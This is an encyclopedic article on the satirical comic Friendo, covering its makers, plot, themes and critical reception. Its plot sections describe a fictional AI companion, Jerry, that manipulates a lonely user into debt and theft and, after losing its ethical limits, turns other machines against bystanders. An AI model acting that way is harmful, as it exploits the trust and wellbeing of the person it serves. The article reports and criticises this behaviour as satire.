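# Friendo: a comic about an AI companion built to sell

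## The comic, its makers and its story

*Friendo* is a satirical five-issue comic about Leo, a struggling actor in near-future Los Angeles, and an artificial friend built to sell him things. The friend appears to him as another man through smart glasses. The product's brand name is Friendo, and Leo's is called Jerry. After a stabbing and an electric shock leave Leo hurt and Jerry defective, the two rob a chain of discount stores while millions watch.

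Alex Paknadel wrote the series and Martin Simmonds drew it. Dee Cunniffe did the colors, Taylor Esposito the lettering and Tim Daniel the design, according to Paste's *Vault Comics & White Noise Announce Partnership for Four New Comic Series*. The publisher, Vault Comics, was an American company then not quite two years old. White Noise is a collective of four British writers: Paknadel, Dan Watters, Ryan O'Sullivan and Ram V. Vault and White Noise announced their partnership after each of the four had sold Vault a series without knowing that the others were doing the same.

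In *ADVANCED REVIEW* and later reviews for the site Comics Bookcase, Zack Quaintance dated the first issue to September 26, 2018, the third to December 19, the fourth to February 13, 2019 and the fifth to March 27. The second issue almost certainly came out on November 14, 2018, the date Quaintance (2018) gave in *Friendo #2 makes good on the first issue’s intriguing promise*. 615 Film's *TOP 5 COMICS TO BUY* (2018), a shopping guide published that day, also includes the issue among the day's new comics. Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo #2*, a page that collects reviews, gives October 24, but *Friendo* is not among the single issues on The Beat's (2018) long list of comics due in shops on that date. Vault may have first scheduled the issue for October 24.

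A paperback collecting all five issues followed in May 2019. Simon & Schuster, the distributor, lists Paknadel's *Friendo* (2019) at 144 pages with a date of May 28. Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo Vol. 1* has May 22, perhaps because comic shops often get a book some days before other booksellers. GlobalComix (2024), an online comics platform, posted the five issues on April 30, 2024, with Vault's blurb for each.

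### How the comic came about

Paknadel, who holds a doctorate in literature, worked day jobs while he was making his name in comics, and one of them gave him the idea for *Friendo*. He described it to Karama Horne in *How to fall into comics 'ass-backwards' with Dr. Alex Paknadel*, a SYFY WIRE interview published after the collected edition came out. Years earlier, he had worked for a digital marketing company that used "targeting algorithms" and "mirrored audiences" and could reach people even after they had left the platform where the advertiser first found them. He remembered asking a developer to imagine what would happen if someone used this for political propaganda. That was well before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy turned out to have taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

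A targeting algorithm chooses which people see which advertisement. The company that sells the advertising space, such as a social network, records each user's age, location, reading and purchases. Tracking code on other companies' websites adds much of what the user does elsewhere. A program uses these records to estimate how likely each user is to click or buy, and advertisers pay to reach the users with the highest estimates.

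"Mirrored audiences" probably means what Facebook called lookalike audiences. The advertiser provides a list of existing customers. The network finds their accounts, works out which traits set them apart, and ranks its other users by how closely they resemble the people on the list. The advertisement then goes to the top few percent, who may never have heard of the product. Paknadel was worried because the procedure works whatever the advertiser is selling, and a list of a party's donors serves as well as a list of people who bought running shoes.

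Paknadel pitched *Friendo* to Vault, where it "gestated for a bit" before the 2016 Brexit referendum in Britain, where he was living, and that year's presidential election in the United States. Given Vault's age, the pitch was probably one of the first the company took. Paknadel and his collaborators then delayed on purpose. Because the news was changing so fast, he asked Damian and Adrian Wassel of Vault to let the team finish each issue late, so that the comic would reach shops weeks after the script and art were approved, instead of the usual months. He wanted to keep pace with events and to reproduce the feeling of being overwhelmed by them. The margin for the first issue was not especially thin, since the earliest review on Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo #1* dates from August 17, 2018, almost six weeks before the release.

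The story Paknadel described includes no real politician or event by name. He told Horne that anyone could write a book about a deranged president, and that a direct treatment would become dated. He wanted to capture the sensation of a time when "you don't know what's true and what's not anymore". Looking back at the finished volume, he thought it was broadly "just me screaming into a bucket", though he could see themes in it.

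Simmonds prepared by studying infographic design and corporate identity, the practice of giving a company a uniform look. Comic Book Yeti's *FRIENDO™, ISSUES #1 & 2* explains that his other work blends realistic drawing with painting, but that he chose a cleaner, more minimal style for *Friendo* to make the pages feel corporate. Trademark signs follow the title and some of the goods in the story, and someone has defaced the Hollywood sign to read "VOID". The comics site Broken Frontier picked out a page on which Simmonds draws an early conversation between Leo and Jerry in panels shaped like the lenses of glasses. Cunniffe also knew the trade that the comic mocks, having worked in publishing and advertising for more than ten years before comics, according to a biographical note in the bookseller Schweitzer's entry for Paknadel's book.

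### Leo, the toy and the glasses

The first issue begins with Leo as a child. (His surname is Joof in the Broken Frontier and Comic Book Yeti reviews.) His father, a preacher dressed in black, stands on a street in Encinitas, a surfing town in southern California, and denounces material things to people who are not listening. The boy, also in black, looks through a shop window at an action figure named Action Joe. He asks to buy it with money he has saved. The father takes the money and pushes it into his son's mouth, as Quaintance recalled when reviewing the last issue.

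Later issues fill in the rest of Leo's childhood. His father kept him away from every possible sin until social services stepped in, according to Comic Crusaders' *Advance Review* of issue 5. Comic Crusaders' *Advance Review* of issue 4 says that Leo grew up without technology and thought what he saw on television was real when he first encountered it. Comic Book Yeti names the foster system as one of the subjects of issue 4, so Leo probably passed through it.

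As an adult, Leo lives off his partner, Rachael, and looks for fame. Wildfires burn around Los Angeles. Entertainment news drones hover outside bedroom windows and use facial recognition to determine who is worth filming. They rate Leo as worthless. To earn money and get noticed, he does ambush marketing, which in the comic means dangerous public stunts that advertise a product without warning. In Quaintance's example, a studio with a film about car crashes can hire someone to wreck a car.

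Leo's own crash comes near the start of issue 1, and reviewers describe it in two ways. Quaintance describes a paid stunt in which Leo crashes a car and almost breaks his body, partly for the fee and partly for his "flagging dreams of fame". In Comic Book Yeti's account, Leo has just killed someone in a car accident, the third such death that year, and shrugs it off because the Bernays Act, which frees brands from responsibility for the harm they do, means that nobody is to blame. Both accounts could be true if the stunt killed a bystander or another driver. This is likely, since the act protects brands and would hardly cover a private accident. Still, Quaintance wrote about such crashes in three reviews and mentioned only the danger to the driver. It remains unclear who died, and whether they died in this crash or another one.

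Rachael buys Leo the glasses to cheer him up. The software uses his answers to four questions to create Jerry, a companion who gives directions and advice but stays only while Leo seems likely to buy something. Comic Crusaders' reviewer of issue 4 thought Jerry had the name and face of a drug dealer Leo used to visit.

At the end of the issue, a man who looks like a vagrant stabs Leo in the back, takes his wallet and remarks that one should never look for meaning in a desert. Quaintance half wondered, without elaborating, whether the attacker was Leo's father. A fallen power line then electrocutes Leo so severely that his bones show. The same shock fried Jerry's circuits, according to Vault's blurb for issue 2 on GlobalComix.

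### The robberies

Issue 2 opens in a desert, where a man without skin walks under a setting sun. Leo has survived, though the scene looks like the afterlife. He goes back to Los Angeles and to Jerry, who wins his affection and keeps him buying. Jerry now also has power over machines in the outside world, and people who threaten to get in the way come to harm, as Quaintance recounted. By this point Leo's friends have dropped him, and he has only Jerry to talk to.

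In issue 3 the pair rob a giant discount store. According to Calum Petrie (2019) in *Comic Book Review*, they reason that they are heading for rock bottom anyway and may as well take back a piece of Leo's ruined childhood. The robbery fails gruesomely, leaving Jerry mangled, with a bloody hole through the torso for the rest of the series. Police take Leo into custody, but a woman he does not know arranges his release without charges, then offers him a job and a car.

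The store belongs to Cornutopia, a chain that stands in for Walmart. Much of the issue is about the company rather than Leo. Twenty years earlier it drove small shopkeepers out of business, and now it is replacing its own workers with machines. Quaintance's *Friendo #3 takes aim at big box retailers* describes a scene in which the owners murder an official of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The owner of the chain also sends a killer named Zajíček, "the Cremator", after Leo. He wears a headband with rabbit ears, and his name is Czech for "little hare".

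By issue 4 the robberies have become Leo's job. He and Jerry drive a red convertible from one big store to the next along the West Coast. According to Vault's blurb, they have the approval of "The Manufacturer", presumably the maker of the Friendo, and an "obscure piece of legislation", surely the Bernays Act, has put them above the law. Millions of people follow the thefts live, and there is a television show about them. Leo has the fame he wanted, but it makes him miserable. He and Jerry both deteriorate. Quaintance, in *Friendo #4 keeps searching for the absurdity ceiling of extreme capitalism*, singled out a double page on which Leo chews a donut while Jerry climbs the wall with his guts showing. Leo is also suicidal, and his whole note is "Not kinky, just sad".

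It is unclear why anyone lets the robberies continue. The Comic Crusaders reviewer thought the stores put up with Leo because he brings them attention, even though sales don't rise. According to Comic Book Yeti, the attention is bad publicity, and the owner has hired Zajíček to stop it. The second version is better supported, since it agrees with Vault's blurbs and the Comic Crusaders reviewer had not yet read the first three issues when writing about the fourth. Both could be partly true if the Manufacturer wants the show and the owner of Cornutopia does not. Either way, Zajíček catches up with the pair at what was to be their last heist, and Leo barely escapes.

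### The desert

The last issue starts with news coverage of Action Joe, the poisonous toy that Leo never had. According to Comic Book Yeti, thousands of the figures were buried on Native American land, with paperwork to make it legal, and have been leaking into the soil and water ever since. Leo, badly wounded and perhaps dying, sets out into the desert to find one, since he has already stolen nearly everything else he ever wanted. Vault's blurb describes him as "off-camera and off the grid" at this stage, but Comic Book Yeti's reviewer, who had read the finished issue, describes two flying cameras, named after fallen angels, that chase him and broadcast the journey.

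Leo reaches the pit, and the toys burn. He sits close to the fire because he is cold and the toxic smoke keeps the flies away. Near death, he speaks of "Time's own honey, steamed and sculpted into the image of its tormentor", a line that Comic Book Yeti took as a hint of what was coming.

Comic Book Yeti gives the fullest account of the strangest part of the comic, in which Leo "literally becomes Action Joe". An earlier image of a moth coming out of a cocoon hints at the change. Leo sees himself as the toy hero, but he has become a hideous monster that merges him with Jerry and the figure, and even Zajíček seems to recognize at least Leo and Jerry in it. When Zajíček is last described, cameras are about to eat him. Headland, who is probably the owner of Cornutopia, takes a blood transfusion every day. He and his donor die of poisoning, and Simmonds draws their bodies to recall the figures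 in the pit. If the poison reached Headland through the donor's blood, his death literally fits another line from the issue: "the things you put into us always find their way into you".

The Comic Crusaders review describes a much quieter ending, a "purposeful anticlimax". Leo's revenge does almost nothing to the system, although it gives other people an opening to act, and Jerry keeps protecting and caring for him whatever the consequences. The review doesn't mention a monster, but that is only weak evidence against one, because the reviewer was avoiding spoilers for the finale. Quaintance also avoided them, promising only that there would be no comfortable resolution.

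The accounts do not make clear whether the change happens to Leo's body or only in the picture that the glasses lay over the world, whether Jerry causes it, or whether Leo survives it as a person. They also do not identify the "surprising hero" in Vault's blurb. Comic Book Yeti says the transformed Leo has a part in "a new culture of people obsessed with the Friendo technology", so the product seems to do well.

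## A friend whose purpose is to sell

Jerry is an app that runs on smart glasses called Glaze. The glasses' maker is known only as The Manufacturer, according to the comics site AIPT's *Friendo: The timely and haunting science fiction we need* (2019), which gives the fullest published account of how a Friendo works.

### From four questions to a man in a suit

When Leo first puts on the glasses, they ask him four questions, and each answer shapes the companion a little further. Quaintance found the questions oblique but found it believable that advanced software could learn a lot from them. Comic Book Yeti took the small number as a joke about people so shallow that four questions are enough. AIPT reports that the app also has full access to its user's history, online and off.

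Most of the information about Leo must come from that history. If each question had ten possible answers, four questions would sort users into only 10,000 groups, and several hundred people in Los Angeles alone would be in Leo's group. His answers probably indicate what sort of company he would like, and the history shows what he might buy.

The result is a confident man with slicked-back hair, a suit and a mischievous grin. He has the voice of Leo's old college roommate, who could talk him into almost anything. The Comic Crusaders reviewer identified the character as a drug dealer instead. The two may be the same person, or the app may have taken the voice from one and the face from the other. The app presumably used them because Leo had trouble refusing either one.

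Jerry gives directions and answers questions, like Apple's Siri. Clyde Hall, who reviewed the first issue for the site DoomRocket, noticed that Jerry is also always trying to sell Leo something, with a "mocking AI smugness" under the supportive manner. The help gives Leo a reason to keep the glasses on. It also informs the selling, since a request for directions shows where he is going and often what he will want when he gets there. Hall also observed that Taylor Esposito letters human speech plainly and uses a bolder style for the Friendo program, advertisements and the readouts of the celebrity drones, so the program looks more like advertising than conversation on the page.

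Jerry stays only while Leo shows purchase intent, a marketing term for signs that a person is about to buy. In online shopping, these signs include comparing prices, returning to a product and leaving it in a basket. Petrie called the purchase-intent condition the app's core component, so it was part of the product as sold and not a result of the later fault.

AIPT describes a stricter rule, under which Friendos appear and stay only when their users buy things. Most of the other reviewers wrote of intent, so wanting something is probably enough for a while. It can't be enough for long, because Leo has to go into debt to keep Jerry around, according to Petrie. A program that estimates intent would soon learn to ignore a customer who browses every day and never pays.

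Comic Book Yeti compared the arrangement to video games that repeatedly prompt players to pay for more energy or for the rest of the game. Leo, though, pays to keep a friend, and the things he buys are almost incidental.

### After the shock

The electrocution at the end of the first issue cracks the glasses and removes what AIPT calls Jerry's "ethical protocols", which means the Manufacturer had put some limits on him. Jerry still sells afterwards. He offers discounts, and Leo spends every penny he can get. Leo also tries to get Rachael to do the same, and she throws him out.

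Jerry also begins to use other machines against people in his way, which Quaintance attributed to Jerry's relentless marketing. The shock may have given Jerry this power, or it may only have removed the rule against using it. The second explanation fits better, because losing its ethical limits would not give a program the ability to control other machines, and an app that sells goods and gives directions must already have connections to shops, maps and payment systems.

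Martin Simmonds and the colorist, Dee Cunniffe, use lens-shaped panels and color to show how Jerry affects what Leo sees. The panels put the reader behind the glasses. Hall noted that Cunniffe gives the hills outside the city earth tones, Hollywood a slightly false tint and the virtual world its own shades. Andy Oliver, the reviewer for Broken Frontier, thought the coloring suited a story in which reality and its online imitation keep merging.

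Petrie's and Quaintance's reviews of issue 3 both indicate that Jerry's visible injuries come from the failed robbery, not the electrocution. He therefore probably still looks like a sleek man in a suit when he begins to hurt people in issue 2, with nothing in his appearance to warn Leo. After the robbery, he looks like a "mauled corpse" (Comic Book Yeti, 2019), and in several panels he is only half formed.

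Simmonds draws Leo as sloppier and more haggard as Jerry decays. The Comic Crusaders reviewer took the hole in Jerry's torso as a symbol of an emptiness that Leo cannot fill. Jerry is a projection and can't be wounded, so within the story the hole is either a fault in the image or something the app has copied from its user. Copying would fit an app that builds itself from its user's answers and history.

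### Selling and holding attention

Critics of technology often accuse companies of engagement optimization, or designing a product to maximize how much time people spend on it and how often they return. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on what AI systems maximize, lists the usual measures for social media: time on the platform, clicks, shares, comments, return visits and session length. Sales optimization means designing a product to maximize how much people buy. Its natural measures are the number of purchases, the amount spent and the share of conversations that end in a sale.

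A companion built to sell, like Jerry, would behave differently from one built for engagement. If a lonely customer with no money wanted to talk all night, a companion built for engagement would keep the person talking, but Jerry would leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined whether real apps use emotional appeals to hold users who say goodbye. If another customer bought an expensive television within a minute and took off the glasses, that would be an excellent result for Jerry, even though so short a session would be a poor one for a product built to hold attention.

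It is less obvious why leaving should help Jerry sell. Suppose that an hour of his company costs the Manufacturer ten cents in computing and that an average sale earns it five dollars. Staying is then profitable whenever the chance of a sale in that hour is above 2%. With Leo, who finds Jerry hard to refuse, the chance would rarely be lower. Saving money is therefore a weak explanation for Jerry's absences. They make more sense as a way to train Leo. He loses his friend whenever he stops shopping and gets him back when he starts again, so Jerry's absence pushes him to buy. This interpretation would explain why a man with no income keeps borrowing to buy things.

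The two kinds of optimization have different aims but can use many of the same methods. Jerry needs Leo's attention to sell him things, and AIPT's reviewer thought Leo had become addicted, spending his time with Jerry at the expense of everything else. A company can also pursue both aims at once, as with Replika, a real companion app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that Replika's character responds warmly when the user buys things for it.

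Engagement and sales figures can both hide harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) warns that time spent and frequency of use may make a product look successful while it displaces contact with other people. In issue 2, Leo loses his partner while his spending rises, so the Manufacturer's sales figures would show him becoming a better customer.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant should serve the buyer, even if that means telling them that nothing meets their requirements. It proposes that a merchant who wants a salesperson should use a separate program with an openly commercial role. Jerry does the salesperson's job while presenting himself as the buyer's friend.

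### Why a sales program would steal

The robberies are hard to explain as sales optimization. Theft gets Leo the goods but earns the seller nothing, so the broken Jerry must be pursuing something other than a sale. No reviewer says what that is, and the explanations that follow are interpretations.

615 Film's *Friendo Issue 3* (2018) explains that Leo, at rock bottom, turns to theft to keep Jerry, his Friendo, engaged, because a Friendo stays online only while its user is buying or thinking about buying. A man choosing goods in a store shows the same signs of wanting them whether or not he means to pay. If Jerry responds only to those signs, robbing a store works as well as shopping there. On this reading, the Manufacturer treated wanting as a sign that the user would pay, which was no longer true once Leo ran out of money.

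The publicity copy for Paknadel's collected edition suggests a different goal. In it, Jerry wants Leo to "spend...steal...kill" to get what he wants. Only the first of these involves paying, so on this reading Jerry still wants Leo to have what he desires but no longer cares whether Leo pays or whether anybody gets hurt.

The second explanation fits the later issues better. According to Leijah Petelka's review for Comicsverse, excerpted on Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo #3* page, Leo goes looking for the toy he was denied as a child partly because of Jerry's influence. The toy is buried in the desert, and no shop could sell it to him. Jerry goes with him anyway and, as Comic Crusaders reports of the last issue, keeps protecting him no matter what. A program that only detected signs of wanting would have no reason to do that, except perhaps to keep a customer alive.

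The Manufacturer's motive is easier to identify. AIPT reports that the woman who gets Leo out of custody is a lawyer for the company that makes the glasses. She tells him about Jerry's fault and asks him to continue robbing Cornutopias while two drones stream the robberies as entertainment. The Manufacturer, not the owner of the stores, wants the robberies to continue, because they advertise its product to an audience of millions while Cornutopia loses the stock. Comic Book Yeti's *FRIENDO, ISSUE #5* (2019) describes how, by the end, Leo has helped to create a culture obsessed with Friendo technology. This motive can't explain the first robbery, though, since it took place before the lawyer made her offer.

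### The argument about blame

Paknadel makes his case through the plot and does not state it as an argument. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. The companion knows what its user wants.
2. Its maker gains when the user buys.
3. The user trusts it as a friend.
4. The Bernays Act frees the maker from liability for any harm.

The conclusion is that nothing corrects the harm.

The third premise separates Jerry from an ordinary salesperson, whose praise most customers discount. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) recommends thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose goals the company sets, because a user's trust in a chatbot is not evidence that its goals match the user's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) warns about an agent that favors an advertiser without the user's knowledge, and proposes requiring the agent to disclose the conflict.

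Disclosure would probably not help Leo. If he steals to keep Jerry, he already understands the terms. His friends have dropped him, the news drones have rated him worthless, and Jerry is almost the only one who still finds him worth any time. Leo seems to trust Jerry more out of need than out of a mistaken belief about whose side Jerry is on.

The fourth premise is the comic's most important invention. The Bernays Act is almost certainly named after Edward Bernays (1891–1995), an Austrian-American pioneer of public relations who used the theories of his uncle, Sigmund Freud, to appeal to unconscious desires. In 1929 he hired women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and presented their cigarettes as "torches of freedom". This made an advertisement look like news, much as Leo's stunts do.

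Leo's car crash shows how the law works. The crash kills the passenger next to him, according to AIPT. Leo, badly hurt, exclaims "Not again!" and then recites a plug for an action film to the crowd. If such a stunt brought in $1 million and did $3 million of damage, a studio that had to pay for the damage would lose $2 million and would not stage it. Under the act, the studio would keep the whole $1 million. The act later protects Leo from arrest too, apparently because his robberies now count as marketing. Cornutopia's owner cannot rely on the police or the courts to stop the robberies, which may be why he hires a killer.

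Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because a customer can walk away, friends can step in, and a government has other powers besides lawsuits. Paknadel removes these safeguards too. Leo is too lonely to leave Jerry, Rachael has given up on him, and Cornutopia's owners murder a tax official. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that every other safeguard has failed, and it is weaker wherever one still works.

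Jerry's malfunction gives the Manufacturer a possible defense. He is broken for most of the story, so Paknadel may be condemning a faulty unit rather than a business model. Jerry does have ethical limits until the shock, and Leo's ruin, the injuries to bystanders and the robberies all come after it. But Quaintance, reading issue 2, saw the villain as a "natural extension of CEO intent", made more powerful by the malfunction and deregulation while a corporate board looks the other way. On his reading, the fault makes Jerry go further in the direction he was already going. *Architectural Wisdom* makes a similar point about social media, arguing that a system promotes outrage because it has learned what its objective rewards, not because it is incompetent.

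Jerry's behavior before the fault partly supports Quaintance. Jerry already mixes selling with his help, speaks in the voice of a man Leo could not refuse, and leaves when Leo isn't shopping. Those features and a lonely customer are enough to produce debt. The attacks on bystanders, however, do seem to require the fault, and a company that installed ethical limits presumably wanted to prevent them. But the lawyer's visit undermines that defense, because by then the Manufacturer knows that Jerry is defective and could repair him or take back the glasses. Instead it offers Leo a job, so the harm from then on results from a business decision.

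Another objection is that Leo shares the blame. Oliver, reviewing the first issue in Broken Frontier, saw in it "our complicity in the surrender of our own identities". He thought Paknadel conveyed this by involving readers so fully in Leo's experiences that they recoil at his choices. Leo makes some of those choices before Jerry exists. AIPT's reviewer pointed to a scene where Leo stops having sex with Rachael to watch television, because he is paid only if his crash makes the evening news. Later he holds up a store at gunpoint and accepts the lawyer's offer.

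Horne, by contrast, suggested to Paknadel that the AI "literally controlled and compelled" Leo. Paknadel answered with the story of his marketing job and neither accepted nor rejected her description. The Comic Crusaders reviewer's word, "enabling", fits the plot better, because Jerry wouldn't need charm, discounts or absences if he could compel Leo.

Leo's guilt does not reduce the Manufacturer's, since a robber and the person who hired him can both be fully to blame. The company also cannot easily excuse itself by pointing to Leo's choices, because it designed Jerry to influence them. But Oliver's point affects what would count as a remedy. If Leo were only a victim, repairing Jerry or repealing the Bernays Act might be enough to free him. Before he owned the glasses, though, he turned away from Rachael to see whether he was on television, and without Jerry he might well have found a substitute.

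## What critics thought

Critics mostly liked *Friendo* from the start, and their scores rose as the series went on. Comic Book Roundup, which averages reviewers' ratings, gives the series 9.0 out of 10.

| Issue | Critics' average | Number of reviews | Lowest score | Average of the critics who scored every issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
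| 4 | 9.3 | 8 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.7 |

Only three people scored all five issues: Christa Harader of Outright Geekery, Eammon Jacobs of Heroes Direct and Quaintance of Comics Bookcase.

### The rise in the scores

The 1.7-point rise in the average score is weak evidence that the comic improved. Fewer than ten critics scored each issue, so one or two of them could change the average a lot, and the group of critics kept changing.

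Pierce Lydon of Newsarama and Dexter Buschetelli of Multiversity Comics gave the first issue its two lowest scores, 6.0 and 6.8. Without them, the average would have been 8.6. Neither critic appears on Comic Book Roundup's pages for the later issues, and their absence raised those issues' averages. They may have stopped because they disliked the opening, or their editors may have given the series to someone else.

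Both sites had other reviewers cover later issues. Newsarama's David Pepose gave issues 2 and 4 a score of 8.0 each. Four different people wrote Multiversity's reviews, so its rising scores of 6.8, 7.7, 9.0 and 9.8 don't show that any one critic came to like the comic more.

The finale's average also benefits from the absence of Petrie and Pepose, who are not among the seven critics on Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo #5* page. Petrie had given issues 2 and 3 a 7.0 in Flickering Myth. If both critics had given the finale the same scores as before, its average would have been 9.3 instead of 9.8.

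The three critics who reviewed the series throughout provide better evidence, because a change of reviewers can't explain a rise in their scores. All three rated the last issue above the first, and their average rose by 1.1 points. That suggests roughly a third of the overall rise came from changes in who was reviewing. But these three are still a biased sample. None gave the first issue less than 8.0, and people who follow a story to its end often grow fond of it.

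Jeffrey Bracey of Comic Crusaders gave issue 4 five out of five, but he hadn't read the earlier issues, so his score doesn't show whether the series improved. Readers' ratings fell from 9.8 for issue 4 to 8.9 for issue 5, though only two readers rated issue 4 and four rated issue 5.

### Complaints about the first issue

Lydon saw potential in the comic but thought "the decompression of the script" left the debut "glitchy at best". In comics, decompression means telling a story slowly, with many panels or pages for each event. Comic Book Roundup quotes only one sentence of Lydon's review and two of Buschetelli's, so much of the reasoning behind the scores is missing.

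A 6 was an ordinary score for Lydon, who gave the same to many superhero comics. In 2013 Lydon had given only a 3 to the first issue of *Alex + Ada*, Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn's comic about a man who receives a lifelike android as a gift. According to Comic Book Roundup, Lydon wrote that "each individual issue must have an arc" and called that opening a "non-event". Lydon probably applied the same rule to *Friendo*, which received twice the score.

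In an advance review for Broken Frontier on August 29, 2018, Andy Oliver found the issue busy, with too much to establish in too few pages. He thought the characters needed "more room to breathe" and felt he had read half of a first chapter.

Lydon and Oliver can both be right, because a comic can be crowded with ideas while its plot moves slowly. The first issue has to explain ambush marketing, the Bernays Act, the celebrity drones, the glasses and Leo's childhood. Oliver also spotted a background game show in which a contestant competes for a year of free health care. Vault had advertised a malfunctioning Jerry and a Leo who would take other people's toys, but Jerry doesn't break until the end of the issue, and Leo doesn't rob anyone until the third. Both critics seem to have felt that the first issue gave them only the setup for the story they expected.

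Other reviewers were more positive. Harader called the issue "fast, fun and slick". Hall admired how Paknadel and Simmonds explained in a single panel how society had sunk so low. Gary Moloney of Monkeys Fighting Robots thought the comic was even better on rereading, which makes its density a strength. Quaintance found the rate of ideas "almost staggering" but thought the characterization needed work, a milder version of Oliver's criticism.

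Pepose liked the comic more than Lydon did, but his review of issue 2 gives some support to Lydon's complaint about pacing. According to Comic Book Roundup, he thought the issue moved "incredibly quickly compared to the last installment". The complaint matters less now than it did in 2018, when someone who bought the first issue for $3.99 had to wait weeks for the next part of the story. Readers of the collected edition can continue immediately.

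Buschetelli called the idea interesting but "somewhat pass" (almost certainly "passé" with the accented letter lost), and said the execution left "a lot to be desired". These criticisms are harder to answer by reading further into the comic.

Several admirers agreed that the idea was not new. Quaintance placed *Friendo* among a growing number of near-future horror comics about capitalism, alongside *Crowded* and *The New World*. Hall wondered whether *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong, had predicted such stories or only made them fashionable. Bracey gave the finale full marks but thought it repeated themes from the 1987 film *RoboCop*. Reviewers often explained Leo's glasses by comparing them to Google Glass, which Google had stopped selling to the public in January 2015.

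Hall argued that *Friendo* stood out for its spirit. He thought it aimed "both barrels" at reality television and manufactured media, then boldly answered its own question with something like an online poll full of pop-up advertisements. Hall defends the comic's humor well, but in doing so he concedes Buschetelli's point about the premise.

### The later issues and the charge of repetition

Two critics who had given the first issue 8.0 rated the second higher. Moloney gave it 9.6 and recommended having a cup of tea ready for afterwards, and Quaintance gave it 9.0. Johnny Hughes of Comic Crusaders gave it a 10, but the excerpt from his review on Comic Book Roundup is almost entirely about how good the comics from Friendo's publisher, Vault, had become.

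Critics had reservations about the structure and art of issue 3. Petrie thought the story picked up in the second half, when Leo is hardly present, and found the new characters so strange that there was no point in guessing what would happen next. Elias Rosner of Multiversity enjoyed the twists but complained of "unintentional melting faces", according to Comic Book Roundup. This is a problem because some faces in the comic are meant to fall apart, and readers need to be able to tell Jerry's decay from a drawing mistake.

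Quaintance asked whether the satire was repeating itself by the fourth issue, since every issue had attacked the same economic system. The writer seems aware of the risk, as a radio host in the issue complains that the saga has "turned into this Looney-Tunes three-ring circus". Quaintance thought that was a fair summary of the plot. He answered that the comic keeps escalating, and that whenever it seems to have reached the limit of "exploitation, greed, or dehumanization", it shows something worse.

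On Comic Book Roundup's *Friendo #4* page, Pepose credits the series with reinventing itself from issue to issue and, more unusually, succeeding. That is a fuller answer than escalation, because a joke can get bigger and still be the same joke. The plot supports him, moving from publicity stunts to personalized selling, discount stores, livestreamed crime and finally a pit of toxic toys. All of these come from the same cause, but each gives Paknadel a different target.

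The reinvention probably made the comic harder to follow. The sudden arrival of new characters in issue 3 bewildered Petrie. Jacobs called issue 4 "near-perfect" but thought one part of its plot was out of place.

Critics also disagreed about how funny the comic was. Gregory Ellner of Multiversity imagined a laugh track running throughout issue 4. Hall responded to the first issue with a nervous "Heh". Dave Robbins of The Brazen Bull wrote that issue 3 would be frightening if it weren't so funny, then wondered if he had that backwards. In a review of issue 4, Robbins described Leo as a terrible person who becomes a hero because everyone else is slightly worse. Bracey praised the social commentary in the finale by comparing it to a stick slowly going through the reader's eye.

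The finale got the warmest reviews. Quaintance thought its images "will and should linger", and Ritesh Babu of AIPT gave it a 10. Hall had given the first issue 8 out of 10. DoomRocket published his review of the last one on March 29, 2019, under a headline that called *Friendo* "one of the year's best comics", though the year was less than three months old. Hall may not have written the headline, since the review was posted under the name "Jarrod", probably the site's editor Jarrod Jones.

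### Rankings and the AIPT essay

The "best of 2018" praise for Friendo was based on an unfinished story, since only three of its five issues came out that year. 615 Film called the third issue "The Most Sadistic & Satisfying Sci-Fi Comic of 2018" in a December 14 headline, five days before it went on sale.

Comics Bookcase's *Top Comics of November 2018* put issue 2 in fifth place, tied with *Fearscape* and *These Savage Shores*, two other Vault series by members of White Noise. The site said it was generally reluctant to rank comics so highly before they had completed a story arc. Quaintance had just given the issue 9.0 on the same site, so the ranking is hardly independent of that review.

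The longest piece of criticism is the AIPT essay, published on February 6, 2019, a week before issue 4. It calls *Friendo* one of the most acclaimed science fiction comics of 2018. The essay argues that the comic is mainly about the feeling of living in a world so absurd that it resembles a joke and so harmful that nobody can laugh. Its opening line reflects this idea: "how are we supposed to know when to stop laughing?" Paknadel later described his aims to Horne in similar terms, so the critic understood him well on this point.

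The essay also observes that Leo is a white man who carries a gun into ordinary shops, and that the law protects him while his popularity grows. It doesn't state the real-life comparison, which is presumably with American gun violence and the leniency that white offenders often receive. On this reading, the Bernays Act exaggerates a protection that some people already have.

Much of the other criticism is about craft. The essay finds the comic cold and detached and argues that Simmonds deliberately uses empty space to make the reader feel Leo's isolation. Quaintance's early doubts about the characters may come from the same coldness. Whether it is a flaw probably depends on how much a reader needs to like Leo.

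Taylor Esposito's speech balloons have no borders, which AIPT took to suggest a world without rules. Oliver thought this let the dialogue blend into Cunniffe's strong colors. Hall found the lettering "a bit timid" at first. AIPT also cited a sandstorm scene in which dust covers some of the words, so the reader, like the characters, cannot make out everything people are saying.

The essay is a useful guide to the comic but not a balanced assessment. It mentions no faults, and it ends by inviting readers to put on their glasses and join in for the next issue. Arielle Saiber, a professor at Bowdoin College in Maine, linked to it five days later on a course blog about world science fiction, without comment.

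### Was it prescient?

Reviewers were calling *Friendo* prescient before it went on sale. Oliver called it one of the "most prescient and disturbing serial comics of 2018 so far", and the AIPT essay also called it prescient. Comic Book Yeti described it as "extremely timely".

"Timely" is a more accurate word than "prescient" for what most of these critics meant, because nobody in 2018 could know whether the comic had predicted anything. Oliver called it prescient because, without the gadgets, Leo's world is "essentially also the one we're living in now". AIPT similarly argued that Jerry already exists, without a face, as the algorithms that learn people's secrets and sell to them. Both critics were praising Paknadel for seeing the present clearly, which his old job in digital marketing would have helped him do.

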